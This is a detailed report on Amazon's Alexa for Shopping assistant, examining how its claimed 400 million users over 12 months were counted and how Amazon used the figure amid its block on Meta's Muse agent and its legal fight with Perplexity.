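# Alexa for Shopping's 400 million users: Amazon's October 2026 figure, how it was counted and how it was used against outside agents

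## The block on Muse and the October announcement

Alexa for Shopping is the AI assistant inside Amazon's online store. On 29 October 2026, Amazon announced that more than 400 million customers had used it in the previous 12 months, a count that may include people who tried it only once. Amazon (2026) released the figure with its third-quarter results, which included net sales of $201.9 billion.

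About five weeks before the October announcement, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, from its store. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, treated the two events as one story. There is good reason to connect them, because on the day of the results Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that he expected Alexa for Shopping to be the main shopping agent customers use at Amazon, ahead of agents from other companies.

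### Buying a coffee grinder, two ways

A shopping agent is software that can carry out steps of a purchase for a person, such as putting a coffee grinder in a basket and placing the order. A chatbot that only answers questions about products or recommends them is not a shopping agent.

An outside agent comes from a company other than the retailer whose store it visits. Amazon calls this a "horizontal agent", which Constantin explains as a general assistant that works across many shops.

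A customer in Amazon's store who wants a quiet grinder for under $100 can ask Alexa for Shopping, which searches what Amazon has on offer. The assistant already has the customer's purchase history, shipping address and payment details, an advantage that Jassy stressed to the analysts. The customer can order a grinder without giving another company a password. The same is true if every good one costs $120 today and the customer leaves an instruction to buy when the price drops. Rufus, the earlier chat assistant that Amazon merged into Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, could already buy an item automatically when it hit a chosen price, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

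To make the same purchase with Muse, at a shop that allows it, the user types the request as a message in the Muse app or WhatsApp. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, where each user has a separate virtual machine, a computer that exists as software in a data centre. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's launch announcement, says that this machine has its own browser, which Muse uses much as a person would, opening the shop's website, reading the pages and filling out the forms. Where the shop requires a login, Muse can use one that the user has shared. A second program on the same machine, which Meta calls the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks the user for permission before it buys the grinder. It can then pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number so that the shop never gets the real one.

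The retailer makes a sale either way, but in the second case it may lose the browsing that comes before the sale, when the customer scrolls past sponsored listings. That is a real loss for a company that earns as much from advertising as Amazon does.

Whether a shopping agent counts as an outside agent depends on whose shop it is buying from, and Amazon's own agent is an outside agent at some shops. Amazon's store also shows some products that other merchants sell on their own websites. For some of these, Forrester describes a "buy for me" option, with which Amazon completes the purchase on the customer's behalf.

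### Twelve days in the store

Meta announced Muse on Tuesday 8 September 2026. It had been in development for a long time, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had previewed it in a 6,500-word manifesto (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Muse launched first in the United States, on phones and the web. Most people can use it for free. Heavier users have two paid plans, at $20 and $100 a month (TechRepublic, *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*).

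Meta presented Muse as a helper for all kinds of errands, not just shopping. It can send an email or get a better price for a used car, and it keeps working on longer jobs after the user closes the app. But *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg has since said people use it most for shopping. More than 10 million people had set it up by October.

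Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Meta declined, and on the evening of Sunday 20 September Amazon began to block the agent. Bishop (2026) reported the block before midnight in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a pop-up notice that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". The notice added that Amazon's customers have agreed to those conditions. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) also reports that the block followed Meta's refusal.

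Muse therefore had unblocked access to Amazon's store for at most twelve days. For the rest of the 12 months covered by Amazon's October figure, customers could not choose between Alexa for Shopping and an unblocked Muse, so the 400 million figure is not evidence that they preferred Alexa for Shopping.

### Amazon's reasons

Amazon gave its reasons piecemeal to several news outlets, and *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) collected them the next day. Spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that, as a general principle, applications that offer to buy things from other businesses should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or ...". Hendrickson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which has to deal with the restaurants it takes orders for, and to an online travel agency, which has to deal with airlines.

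The comparison is fair if Muse is a middleman, a business that takes customers' orders for the shop's goods, but it fits less well if Muse is closer to a tool. A person who uses Muse at Amazon already has an Amazon account and has asked software to operate it. Few people think a shopper needs the store's consent to use a screen reader or a password manager, though unlike Muse, neither of those can shop while its user is asleep. Much of the dispute depends on whether Muse is more like a middleman or a tool, a question an American appeals court had answered about a different agent only weeks before.

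Amazon's specific complaints were narrower. It told the news site GeekWire that Meta never said Muse would be visiting the store, that the agent does not identify itself while it browses, and that it appears to capture and keep customers' login details. It told Business Insider that Muse also scrapes account data, meaning it automatically copies the information from the page. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages, so people see products chosen without regard to their own history. Unlike the others, that last complaint is about the quality of suggestions rather than security.

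### What Meta answered, and what it did not

Meta has not publicly responded to the block, and it did not reply to requests for comment from Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire. It had already addressed passwords in its launch announcement of 8 September, where it wrote that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Meta said there that any login a person shares goes into secure storage, and that Muse can use it without seeing it.

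Amazon's and Meta's statements are mostly compatible, although TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) found that they partly contradict each other. Amazon says that Muse captures and stores login details, and Meta says that the AI model cannot read them. By Meta's own description, the credentials, including passwords that a person types into Muse's browser by hand, are stored on the user's virtual machine in Meta's cloud. That comes close to conceding Amazon's charge. Meta's design is reassuring for a shopper worried that a chatbot might reveal a password. A retailer may worry instead that a growing number of its customers' logins are now stored in another company's data centre, which the design does not change.

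It also doesn't quite rule out access by Meta itself. In the same announcement, Meta promises a version for later in 2026, called Muse Confidential VM, that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". The version Amazon blocked presumably lacked that protection. Meta says it keeps the data on the machine away from its advertising systems. Its commitment on training is weaker, because it uses people's interactions to train its models unless they opt out.

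Amazon's complaint about identification has gone unanswered. Software normally sends its name with each request to a website, and a bot can use that name to identify itself. Meta's announcement explains at length how Muse asks its user for permission, but does not mention whether it identifies itself to the shop. If Amazon is right that it does not, the complaint is reasonable, because a retailer that cannot tell an agent from a customer cannot easily set rules for agents or work out why an order went wrong. However, Amazon was able to recognise Muse well enough to block it, so any disguise did not last long.

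Neither side has offered much evidence for its account. None of the reports on the block cites traffic logs or a technical analysis from Amazon, which said that Muse "appears" to capture login details. Meta relies on its own description of Muse's design. Outsiders can partly assess only the complaint about login storage, because Meta's description supports part of Amazon's allegation. The scraping charge is harder to judge because any agent that looks up an old order for its user has to read account data from a page, and the public record does not establish whether Muse did more than that.

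### The Perplexity case

Amazon was already in a similar dispute with Perplexity, a smaller AI company whose web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent that can shop. On 31 October 2025 a lawyer for Amazon, Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently in the store and told it to keep its agents out. Amazon sued the following Tuesday, alleging computer fraud because Comet did not disclose when it was shopping for a real person, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026), but about a week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above it, put the order on hold. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the order out.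 The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids unauthorised "access" to a computer, and the judges held that, on the facts before them, it was the user who accessed Amazon's site, with the agent as a tool. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) notes that no appeals court had faced the question before. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the court let its ruling stand, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. On 21 September, the day after it began to block Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of having told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's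 own servers contradicted. No injunction now keeps Perplexity out, and the suit continues in the district court in northern California.

Amazon's loss in August did not prevent it from barring another agent in September. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law and its Californian counterpart. The court did not order Amazon to open its store to anyone, and Amazon needs no injunction to turn an agent away with a pop-up. In the pop-up, Amazon reminds customers of a contract and accuses nobody of hacking, which fits the new legal position.

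It is unclear whether Muse would fare as well as Comet in court. The appeals court limited its ruling to the facts in the record and declined to set broader principles about AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network. One of those facts, according to Ropes & Gray, was that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Shoppers run the Comet browser themselves, while Muse's browser runs on a machine in Meta's cloud. Muse's visits therefore come from Meta's data centre, which seems to make it harder to argue that only the user "accesses" the store. A judge might still accept that argument, since the user gives the instructions in both cases.

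### Other companies' agents, and the talks with Meta

Amazon's notice is worded to cover any unauthorised AI agent, and Grok Bot, the agent from Elon Musk's SpaceX, seems to have received it too. *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), from the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that on 15 October a user of the social network X posted a screenshot of Grok Bot getting the same message. This is only one user's screenshot, but it matches the notice that Muse users saw in September. Musk suggested letting Grok Bot shop somewhere else, where it might find the goods cheaper.

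The evidence that Amazon blocks Google's and OpenAI's agents is thinner. TechSpot wrote on 25 September that Amazon was "actively working to block" them as well, but this describes an intention, and the report gave no date or statement from Amazon. It also came out a few days before OpenAI launched Dots, its answer to Muse, so it cannot show how Amazon treats Dots. Separately, Amazon blocked more of the crawlers that fetch web pages for ChatGPT in November 2025, according to *Amazon Blocks ChatGPT, Meta Melts Down, Streaming Platforms Fight Churn*, from the marketing newsletter CMO TLDR. Crawlers read pages and do not buy anything, so even if the newsletter is right, that block is little evidence of a ban on purchases by agents. These reports do not establish that Amazon bars Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents today, though its conditions would seem to allow it to.

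The block on Muse was still in force on 25 November 2026, the date of the most recent report on it, and nothing published since suggests a change by early December. Herrera, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss a deal to connect Muse to the store. The companies already do business elsewhere. Amazon's results release lists Meta among the customers that signed new agreements with its cloud division. Jassy said at a conference in November that Amazon had not ruled out letting outside agents in, provided they offered a "fair exchange of value".

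According to Herrera, two of the main subjects of the talks are search results and advertising. Advertising brings Amazon $68.6 billion a year, nearly a tenth of its revenue, but it was not among the reasons that Amazon gave in September. Amazon's executives also fear that agents will weaken the company's relationship with its customers. The reasons given in September may still have been sincere, and the talks also cover how Muse would connect to the store, which is where a fix for the login problem would have to come from. But a Muse that identified itself and stored no passwords would still skip the ads, and it is hard to believe that Amazon would simply have allowed it. Any agreement would probably need the approval of both chief executives, and Herrera's sources did not know whether the companies would reach one.

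## What Alexa for Shopping does and where shoppers meet it

### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

Alexa for Shopping is largely Rufus under a new name, with access to what the customer has told Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon launched Rufus in February 2024 as a test for a small group of American users of its phone app. At that point it was only a chatbot that could recommend products and answer questions like "is this jacket machine washable?" from the product's listing, its reviews and other customers' answers. In July 2024 Amazon opened it to all its American customers, just before that year's Prime Day sale, according to heise online's *Amazon launches AI shopping assistant Rufus in the US*. Versions for Canada and Amazon's European stores followed.

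In 2025 Rufus became a shopping agent, with functions such as automatic buying and filling a basket from a customer's past orders. On 13 May 2026 Amazon combined it with Alexa+, the generative-AI version of its general voice assistant, and dropped the name Rufus in the United States. MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* describes this as mainly a change of branding and interface, with Rufus's technology still running parts of the assistant. That seems fair for most of the functions, but two changes were more substantial. The assistant gained access to customers' conversations with Alexa at home, and Amazon began to show its answers in the main search bar, where people who had never looked for it would come across it.

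Amazon now uses the name Alexa for Shopping for Rufus, the older product, too. In its guide to the assistant, updated on 29 October 2026, Amazon writes that Alexa for Shopping has been helping American customers "since launching in February 2024", when only Rufus existed. By that usage, someone who asked Rufus a single question in December 2025 has used Alexa for Shopping. This matters for Amazon's user figure, which reaches back to the autumn of 2025.

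Amazon began using the name abroad on 12 November 2026, two weeks after it announced the 400 million figure. It launched Alexa for Shopping in Germany and Austria (Hesse, 2026, *Alexa für Shopping*) and in Canada (Blake, 2026, *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada*). In Japan, it renamed an assistant that customers already had (CoRRiENTE, 2026, *Amazon、AIショッピングアシスタント「Rufus」を「Alexa for Shopping」に刷新*), so the assistant there was still called Rufus when Amazon published its figure.

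### Following one purchase

In its launch announcement, Amazon gives the example of a customer who wants a laptop for a child at college. The customer opens the Amazon app and can type a question into the ordinary search bar or a separate chat window. They can also speak or upload a photo. When the customer uses the search bar, software must first decide whether the words are a question. Amazon counts both "Compare Kindles" and "Where is my order?" as questions, but does not explain in the announcement how the software distinguishes them from ordinary searches.

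The assistant then answers using product listings, prices, reviews and other web pages. Depending on the request, the customer gets a few recommended laptops, a side-by-side comparison, or a longer shopping guide organised around what they care about most.

In Amazon's example, the right laptop costs too much, so the customer asks for a price alert. A few days later, their Amazon Echo smart speaker announces that the laptop has dropped to the target price, and they tell Alexa to buy it. Customers need to switch on voice purchasing first, according to Amazon's instructions for holiday shopping with Alexa. Alexa then gives the total price and asks for confirmation before ordering with the default payment method and address.

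### What the assistant can look up about a customer

The assistant can draw on account data, including past orders, browsing history, shopping lists and earlier conversations. Amazon also stores details such as family members, pets, interests and dietary needs. In an example Amazon gave in 2025, a customer whose golden retriever sheds asks about a robot vacuum cleaner, and the assistant mentions how well it handles pet hair.

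Since the merger, this information has moved in both directions between the store and the home. In another of Amazon's launch examples, a customer types "An E07 error code is flashing on my dishwasher" into the search bar. The customer had once asked Alexa+ on an Echo Show smart display for the best detergent for a Bosch dishwasher, so the assistant already has the brand. It explains that the code means a drying problem and suggests some fixes, one of which works. The example is Amazon's own illustration, so it describes how the data is meant to move but is not evidence that the assistant gets such things right. The customer in it also uses Alexa for Shopping without shopping for anything.

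Amazon's help page *About Alexa for Shopping* says this memory belongs to the customer's logged-in profile and applies across the store's website and app, Echo devices, the Alexa app and website, Fire tablets and Fire TV. Customers can ask what the assistant has stored about them, correct or delete it, and review past conversations on a history page. The help page does not mention a setting that would stop the store from using conversations with an Echo in the kitchen. Amazon advises customers not to share sensitive information with Alexa if they do not want it used.

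In 2025 Amazon also planned to add customers' activity on Kindle, Prime Video and Audible to Rufus's memory "in the coming months". Neither the May launch announcement nor the October guide confirms that it did.

### When it can buy without another click

Most of the assistant's work ends before payment. It can put a customer's usual dog treats in the basket, but the customer still has to check out. The same is true of Scheduled Actions, instructions that the assistant carries out later or on a regular schedule. For example, a customer can ask it to add sunscreen to the basket if the price falls to $10 and the last purchase was more than two months ago.

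Auto-Buy is the main exception. The customer names a product and a target, such as $15 or 30% off. The assistant checks the price regularly and, when it reaches the target, places the order with the default payment method and shipping address. According to Amazon's 2025 description of Rufus, an instruction stays active for six months unless the customer cancels it, so an order could go through long after the customer has forgotten about it. Amazon therefore sends a notification and allows 24 hours to cancel for free.

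In 2025, only members of Prime, Amazon's paid membership programme, could use Auto-Buy. In its announcements since May 2026, Amazon lists automatic buying among the assistant's functions and describes the assistant as a whole as open to non-members, but does not say whether Auto-Buy is still limited to Prime members.

Amazon also wrote in 2025 that customers who use Auto-Buy save an average of 20% per purchase, but it did not say what price it was comparing with. If it used the price on the day of the request, a saving is almost guaranteed, because the customer sets a target below that price and the order goes through only if the price falls to the target. The price paid might still not be low compared with the item's prices over the past year.

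### Comparisons, price history and other shops

The price history is a better check on that. A customer can tap "Price History" on a product's page, or ask the assistant, to see how Amazon's price for the item has changed. In the United States the chart goes back 30, 90 or 365 days. PYMNTS's *Amazon's Alexa Offers Customers 365-Day View of Price History* (2026) reported that more than 50 million customers had checked it between its launch in 2024 and June 2026.

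The length of the chart matters in November. Blake notes that the tool reached Canada under its new name a week before Amazon's Black Friday sale there, and considers it possibly the most useful feature because shoppers can check whether a deal is real. With a full year of prices, they can compare this year's offer with last year's. According to CoRRiENTE, shoppers in Japan have at most 90 days of prices, which in mid-November go back only to mid-August.

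A customer can select several products in the search results and have the assistant compare their features, prices and reviews side by side. The "Compare with Similar" button on product pages does much the same, starting from a single product. The "Update Me When" function checks Amazon and the wider web for news, such as a new Kindle or an artist's tour, and notifies the customer.

Products from other merchants' websites appear under the name Shop Direct. Customers can follow a link and buy from the merchant or, for some products, tap "Buy for Me" to have Amazon place the order. Buy for Me is less independent than Auto-Buy because it needs one tap from the customer, but it is the function most like what Muse does.

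### The hundred functions of October 2026

On the day of its third-quarter results, Amazon announced that the assistant could handle more than 100 everyday tasks. It can create and edit shopping lists and add items to baby and wedding registries. It can also skip a delivery or change how often one comes under Subscribe & Save, Amazon's scheme for regular orders. Customers can ask it about an unrecognised charge, a gift card balance or a late refund, or ask it to change delivery instructions. Walk-Morris (2026) notes in *Amazon adds over 100 Alexa for Shopping functions* that these functions are for American customers in the app and on the website.

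It is not clear how many of the hundred were new. Walk-Morris describes them as additional, but Amazon's guide says only that the assistant "can now handle" that many, and gives examples instead of a full list. In 2025, Rufus could already do some related jobs, such as tracking packages, explaining refunds and billing, and helping with cancellations and returns. Part of the change seems to be that the assistant now does things in the customer's account that it used to explain.

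Many of these tasks are customer service. So is a function introduced in September 2026 that lets American customers ask whether a suspicious email, text or call really came from Amazon. Amazon says that 360,000 people a year used to ask its customer service staff that question. A person who checks a suspicious message or chases a refund has not asked for help choosing a product. The October functions came too late to add much to a count announced the same day, but package tracking and help with returns had been available throughout the 12 months.

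### Where shoppers meet it

Customers can reach the assistant in several places, and in some of them it appears without their having asked for it.

| Place | What the shopper does | Sought out or shown unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Main search bar in the app | Types a question as if searching | Shown unasked |
| AI overviews above search results in the app and on product pages | Searches, or opens a product page | Shown unasked |
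| Alexa icon in the app and on the website | Taps or clicks the icon | Sought out |
| Buttons on product pages, such as "Price History" | Taps the button | Button shown unasked, answer sought out |
| Echo devices | Speaks, or touches the screen of an Echo Show | Sought out, though alerts set earlier arrive by themselves |
| Text messages, by invitation in the US | Accepts terms, links a phone number and writes to a contact | Sought out |

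The search bar is the most important of these, because almost everyone who shops at Amazon uses it. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that the new search experience appears by default, whereas users had to click a blue and orange icon to open Rufus. The difference is a little smaller than that, because in the first test version of Rufus, in 2024, a customer who typed a question into the app's search bar got a chat box at the bottom of the screen and had to swipe it down to return to the normal results. By 2025 Amazon was also promoting Rufus on its homepage and product pages. Some people therefore probably came across Rufus by accident, but since May 2026 it has been much easier to come across the shopping assistant that way.

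Shoppers have to do even less to get the overviews, which are short AI-written summaries of a type of product and what to look for in it. They appear above the search results, and a customer can scroll past one without reading it. Amazon said in May that millions of customers already had them and that it was extending them to all American shoppers. If everyone who is shown an overview counts as having used the assistant, the total includes people who never noticed it. Even a count limited to people who type a question would include a customer who wrote "Where is my order?" in the search bar without particularly wanting to talk to an AI.

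Product pages are somewhere in between. Besides the overview, a page may have a link labelled "Why you might like this", which opens an explanation based on the customer's preferences. Customers tap it deliberately but may not realise that it involves Alexa for Shopping.

It is also unclear whether shopping on Echo devices is part of Alexa for Shopping. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) included Echo devices in the May launch. The full Amazon store was then coming to two large models with screens, the Echo Show 15 and 21, for customers with Alexa+, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fuses Alexa+ and Rufus Into Personalized AI Shopping Assistant*. But Amazon's help page uses the name Alexa for Shopping for what customers see in its app and on its website, and a separate page, *Shopping with Alexa+*, covers spoken commands such as "Check out my cart". Someone who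 reorders dog food by talking to a speaker could reasonably be classed as a user of either.

The newest way to use the assistant is by text message. On 6 November 2026, Amazon began letting a small group of invited American customers research products, track prices and buy things by text (Coglianese, 2026, *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*). Customers first have to accept Amazon's terms and link a phone number, after which the assistant is a contact called "Alexa Shopping" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout*). The format is similar to that of Muse on WhatsApp. Amazon planned to extend the service to millions more people within weeks, but it published its user figure in October, so use by text can't have contributed to it.

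### Who can use it

The assistant is free for anyone signed in to an Amazon account and does not require Prime, an Echo or the Alexa app. These terms applied in the United States from May. Blake, Hesse and CoRRiENTE report that shoppers in the countries that followed in November do not need Prime or an Echo either.

The assistant differs between those countries. Price Alerts were not available in Canada at launch, though Amazon promised them in the coming weeks and months. Blake's list of the Canadian version's features does not include Auto-Buy or "Buy for Me", and neither does CoRRiENTE's description of the Japanese version. Both versions can fill a basket, which is just enough to make them shopping agents. The case for calling Alexa for Shopping an agent that buys things for people rests mainly on the American version.

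It is harder to establish whether Alexa for Shopping is available in Britain and India. In June, PYMNTS listed both, along with the United States and Canada, as countries where customers could see price history in Alexa for Shopping. But Canada did not get the assistant under that name until November, so the list may only mean that price history was available through Rufus in some of these countries.

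### What Amazon has published about the models

Amazon's most detailed description for customers dates from 2025 and is about Rufus. Rufus then used several large language models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model. The custom model drew on Amazon's product catalogue, customer reviews, customers' questions and answers, and information from the web. Rufus accessed the models through Bedrock, the Amazon cloud service that offers AI models to businesses. A program called a router picked a model for each question based on the model's capability, its speed and the likely quality of its answer.

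Rufus also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant texts and gives them to the model along with the question. Amazon named *The New York Times*, *USA Today*, *Good Housekeeping* and *Vogue* among the sources for questions about products and trends. Retrieval lets a model use reviews published after its training ended, though it can still misread what it finds.

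Amazon does not name any of the models behind Alexa for Shopping in either the launch announcement or the October guide. Parts of Rufus still run behind the new name, so the 2025 mix of models may well still be in use, perhaps with newer versions. Even in 2025, Amazon did not say which version of Claude Sonnet it used or what share of questions went to each model.

These announcements also include no error rate or test results for the assistant's answers. On the help page, Amazon says the assistant "may not always get things right" and invites customers to rate it with a thumbs up or down. Amazon refers customers there to its general privacy notice for how it uses their data, but does not say on that page whether it trains its models on their shopping conversations.

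## How the 400 million was counted

Amazon says more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the past 12 months, as Constantin reports from the third-quarter results. Jassy gave analysts the same number for the last year, according to *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026). *Alexa for Shopping* (Schock, 2026), an AI-assisted article from a German smart-home site, also attributes the figure to Amazon.

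If "used" has its ordinary meaning, the figure is a twelve-month reach, the number of different customers who used the assistant at least once in the past 12 months. Someone who asked a single question about a kettle last December counts the same as someone who talks to the assistant every morning. Technology companies often report monthly active users instead, the number of different people who used a service at least once in a given month. The two counts can differ widely.

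### Yearly reach and monthly users

Two chatbots can have the same number of monthly active users but reach different numbers of people over a year. For example, if a hundred regular customers use a garden shop's chatbot every month, and a different hundred people each month try it once and never return, it has 200 active users a month. Over a year it reaches 1,300 people, the 100 regulars plus 1,200 one-time users. If another shop's chatbot has the same 200 users every month, it reaches only 200 people in a year.

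Amazon's yearly figure implies an average monthly audience of between about 33 million and 400 million. Each of the 400 million customers was active in at least one of the 12 months, so the monthly counts must add up to at least 400 million, or an average of about 33 million. The average would be that low only if every customer used the assistant in just one month, and it would reach 400 million only if every customer used it every month. If Amazon's customers behaved like those of the first garden shop, the average would be about 62 million.

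Amazon must know the assistant's monthly user count, because Jassy told analysts in October 2025 how fast it was growing, but he did not give the number. In the same part of his remarks, according to the *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he said that tens of millions of customers used Amazon Lens, its photo search tool, each month. So Amazon does sometimes publish a shopping tool's monthly audience. For the assistant, it counted users over a longer period, which gives a number at least as high as any single month in that period would.

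Amazon may have counted users over a year simply because many people shop there only a few times a year. A monthly count would miss a loyal customer who needed nothing in September, for example. But a yearly count is weak evidence of habitual use, which Jassy was predicting when he told analysts that Alexa for Shopping would be the main agent customers use at Amazon.

### What the wording leaves open

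Amazon has not said what a customer must do to count as a user. Typing a question into the chat window surely counts, but it is less clear whether tapping "Price History" on a product page does. Amazon had reported about 50 million people making price checks by June, so these checks alone could not account for the 400 million unless far more people made them than that.

The AI overviews above the search results could make a much bigger difference to the count if Amazon includes people who merely scroll past them. The word "used" more naturally suggests that the customer did something, but that reading would still include people who typed a question into the search bar without looking for an AI.

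It is also unclear whether the count includes voice shopping on Echo devices. It seems to have been excluded in October 2025, when Amazon (2025) reported 250 million customers for Rufus in its third-quarter results and listed shopping conversations with Alexa+ separately. The two products have been harder to tell apart since Amazon merged them. In its second-quarter results in July 2026, Amazon (2026) wrote that "hundreds of millions of customers" were "now using new Alexa experiences". It did not define those experiences, but the same item goes on to discuss Alexa for Shopping. These customers probably overlap heavily with Alexa for Shopping's users, so adding the two groups together would count many people twice.

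A "customer" also may not be one person. Accounts are the easiest thing for Amazon to count. If the 400 million counts accounts, it understates the number of people when a family of four shares a login, and overstates it when somebody has separate accounts for home and work. Nobody outside Amazon can say which effect is larger without knowing how common each arrangement is.

About 340 million people live in the United States, so Amazon's count of 400 million customers must include people in other countries, unless a great many people have several accounts. In those countries, the assistant was still called Rufus when Amazon published the figure.

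American customers also used the assistant under the name Rufus for much of the period. Amazon retired that name in the United States on 13 May 2026, between six and a half and seven and a half months into the 12 months counted. The exact figure depends on whether "the past 12 months" means the year to 30 September, when the quarter ended, or the year to the announcement on 29 October. Counting users under both names is reasonable for a product that changed its name and kept much of its technology. But many of the 400 million may never have seen the words "Alexa for Shopping", and some may have used only the older chatbot.

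### From 250 million to 400 million

Amazon gave user counts with its results in October 2025, July 2026 and October 2026, and they look like a steady climb.

| Announced | Count | Window | Name of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 250 million | "This year", about ten months | Rufus |
| 30 July 2026 | Over 350 million | Past 12 months | Alexa for Shopping, including use as Rufus |
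| 29 October 2026 | Over 400 million | Past 12 months | Alexa for Shopping, including use as Rufus |

The first and last rows cover different lengths of time, so the 60% increase between them doesn't measure how much the audience grew in a year. The first count began in January 2025 and covered about ten months, while the last covers twelve. A longer window counts more people even if the service has not grown. In the first garden shop, where nothing changes from month to month, the ten-month reach is 1,100 and the twelve-month reach is 1,300.

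Amazon's 250 million left out November and December 2024. As a rough correction, adding two months at the same average pace would bring it to 300 million. The true number was probably lower, because some of the people who used Rufus in those two months also used it in 2025 and were already counted. Rufus also had fewer users in 2024, although those months include the Christmas rush. A twelve-month count in October 2025 would therefore probably have been between 250 million and 300 million, which puts growth over the following year somewhere between a third and 60%.

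That correction accounts only for timing. The product also changed, and some of the growth may come from people who type into the main search bar and, since May 2026, get an answer from the assistant. They can reasonably be counted as users, but their searches are weaker evidence of demand for an AI assistant than deliberate taps on its icon would be.

The July and October 2026 counts are easier to compare, since both cover 12 months and came after the merger. On the July call, Jassy said, "Over 350 million customers have used it in the last 12 months" (Amazon, 2026). Three months later the number was over 400 million. The apparent gain of 50 million is imprecise because both figures are minimums. If Amazon announces a new total each time it passes another 50 million, "over 350 million" could mean anything from 351 million to 399 million, and the gain could be anything from a few million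 to nearly 100 million.

The yearly window also moves forward with each announcement. Between July and October 2026, people who had last used the assistant in the late summer of 2025 dropped out of the count, and people who used it for the first time joined. The total changes only by the difference between the two groups, so many people could leave without it falling. A customer who gave up on the assistant in December 2025 was still among the 400 million in October 2026.

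### What grew by 140%

Reports differ on one of the older growth rates. In *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%*, PYMNTS wrote that Rufus had "250 million active customers, up 140% year over year". If that were right, Rufus would have had about 104 million active customers in the same period of 2024.

The transcript of the October 2025 call shows that this combines two separate claims. Jassy said that Rufus had had 250 million active customers that year, "with monthly users up 140% year-over-year". The 140% growth was in monthly users, and he did not say how many there were. The transcript comes from a third party and contains some errors (Quick Suite, an Amazon product for office workers, appears as "QuickSleep"), but "monthly users" is unlikely to be a mishearing, and the sentence makes sense with that wording.

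Jassy's phrase "active customers" probably caused some of the confusion. In most reports on apps, an active user is someone who used the service in the last day, week or month. Jassy applied "active" to anyone who had used Rufus since January. In its written results for the same quarter, Amazon omitted the word and said 250 million customers had used Rufus "this year".

### What the 570% adds

Jassy also told analysts that customer interactions had grown 570% year over year, which means there were 6.7 times as many as a year earlier. Amazon uses interactions to measure how much people use the assistant, so this growth does not show that the number of users rose by the same amount.

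If users and interactions grow at different rates, dividing one by the other shows how use per person has changed.

| Period | Users compared with a year earlier | Interactions compared with a year earlier | Interactions per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | Monthly users up 140%, or 2.4 times | Up 210%, or 3.1 times | About 1.3 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Active users nearly doubled | Over 5 times | At least about 2.5 times |
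| Third quarter of 2026 | Not in the reports by Constantin or Herrera | Up 570%, or 6.7 times | Unknown |

The second row is the most striking. If the average active user had four interactions with the assistant in a given period of 2025, the average a year later was about ten. This is better evidence of heavier use than the yearly count, but because it is an average, a minority of enthusiasts could account for much of the increase.

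The same calculation for the third quarter needs a growth rate for users, because the 570% alone is not enough to work out how much interactions per user rose. If active users had doubled again, interactions per user would have risen about 3.4 times. If users had tripled, the rise would have been only about 2.2 times, less than in the second quarter despite the larger headline number.

Even the second-quarter calculation depends on how one reads an ambiguous sentence. Amazon wrote that use of the assistant had accelerated in the second quarter, with "active users close to doubling and interactions up over 5x year-over-year". Retail Dive (2026) applied "year-over-year" to both numbers, but PYMNTS applied it only to interactions, reporting in *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* that active users had nearly doubled "during the quarter". If PYMNTS is right, users probably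 more than doubled over the full year, and interactions per user rose by less than 2.5 times.

The PYMNTS reading has some support. Amazon moved the assistant into the search bar halfway through that quarter, which could have brought in many users at once. And if active users nearly doubled over a year, they grew more slowly than the 140% Jassy had reported for monthly users in October 2025, which would be odd to call acceleration. Amazon may have been comparing with the previous quarter, or referring mainly to interactions.

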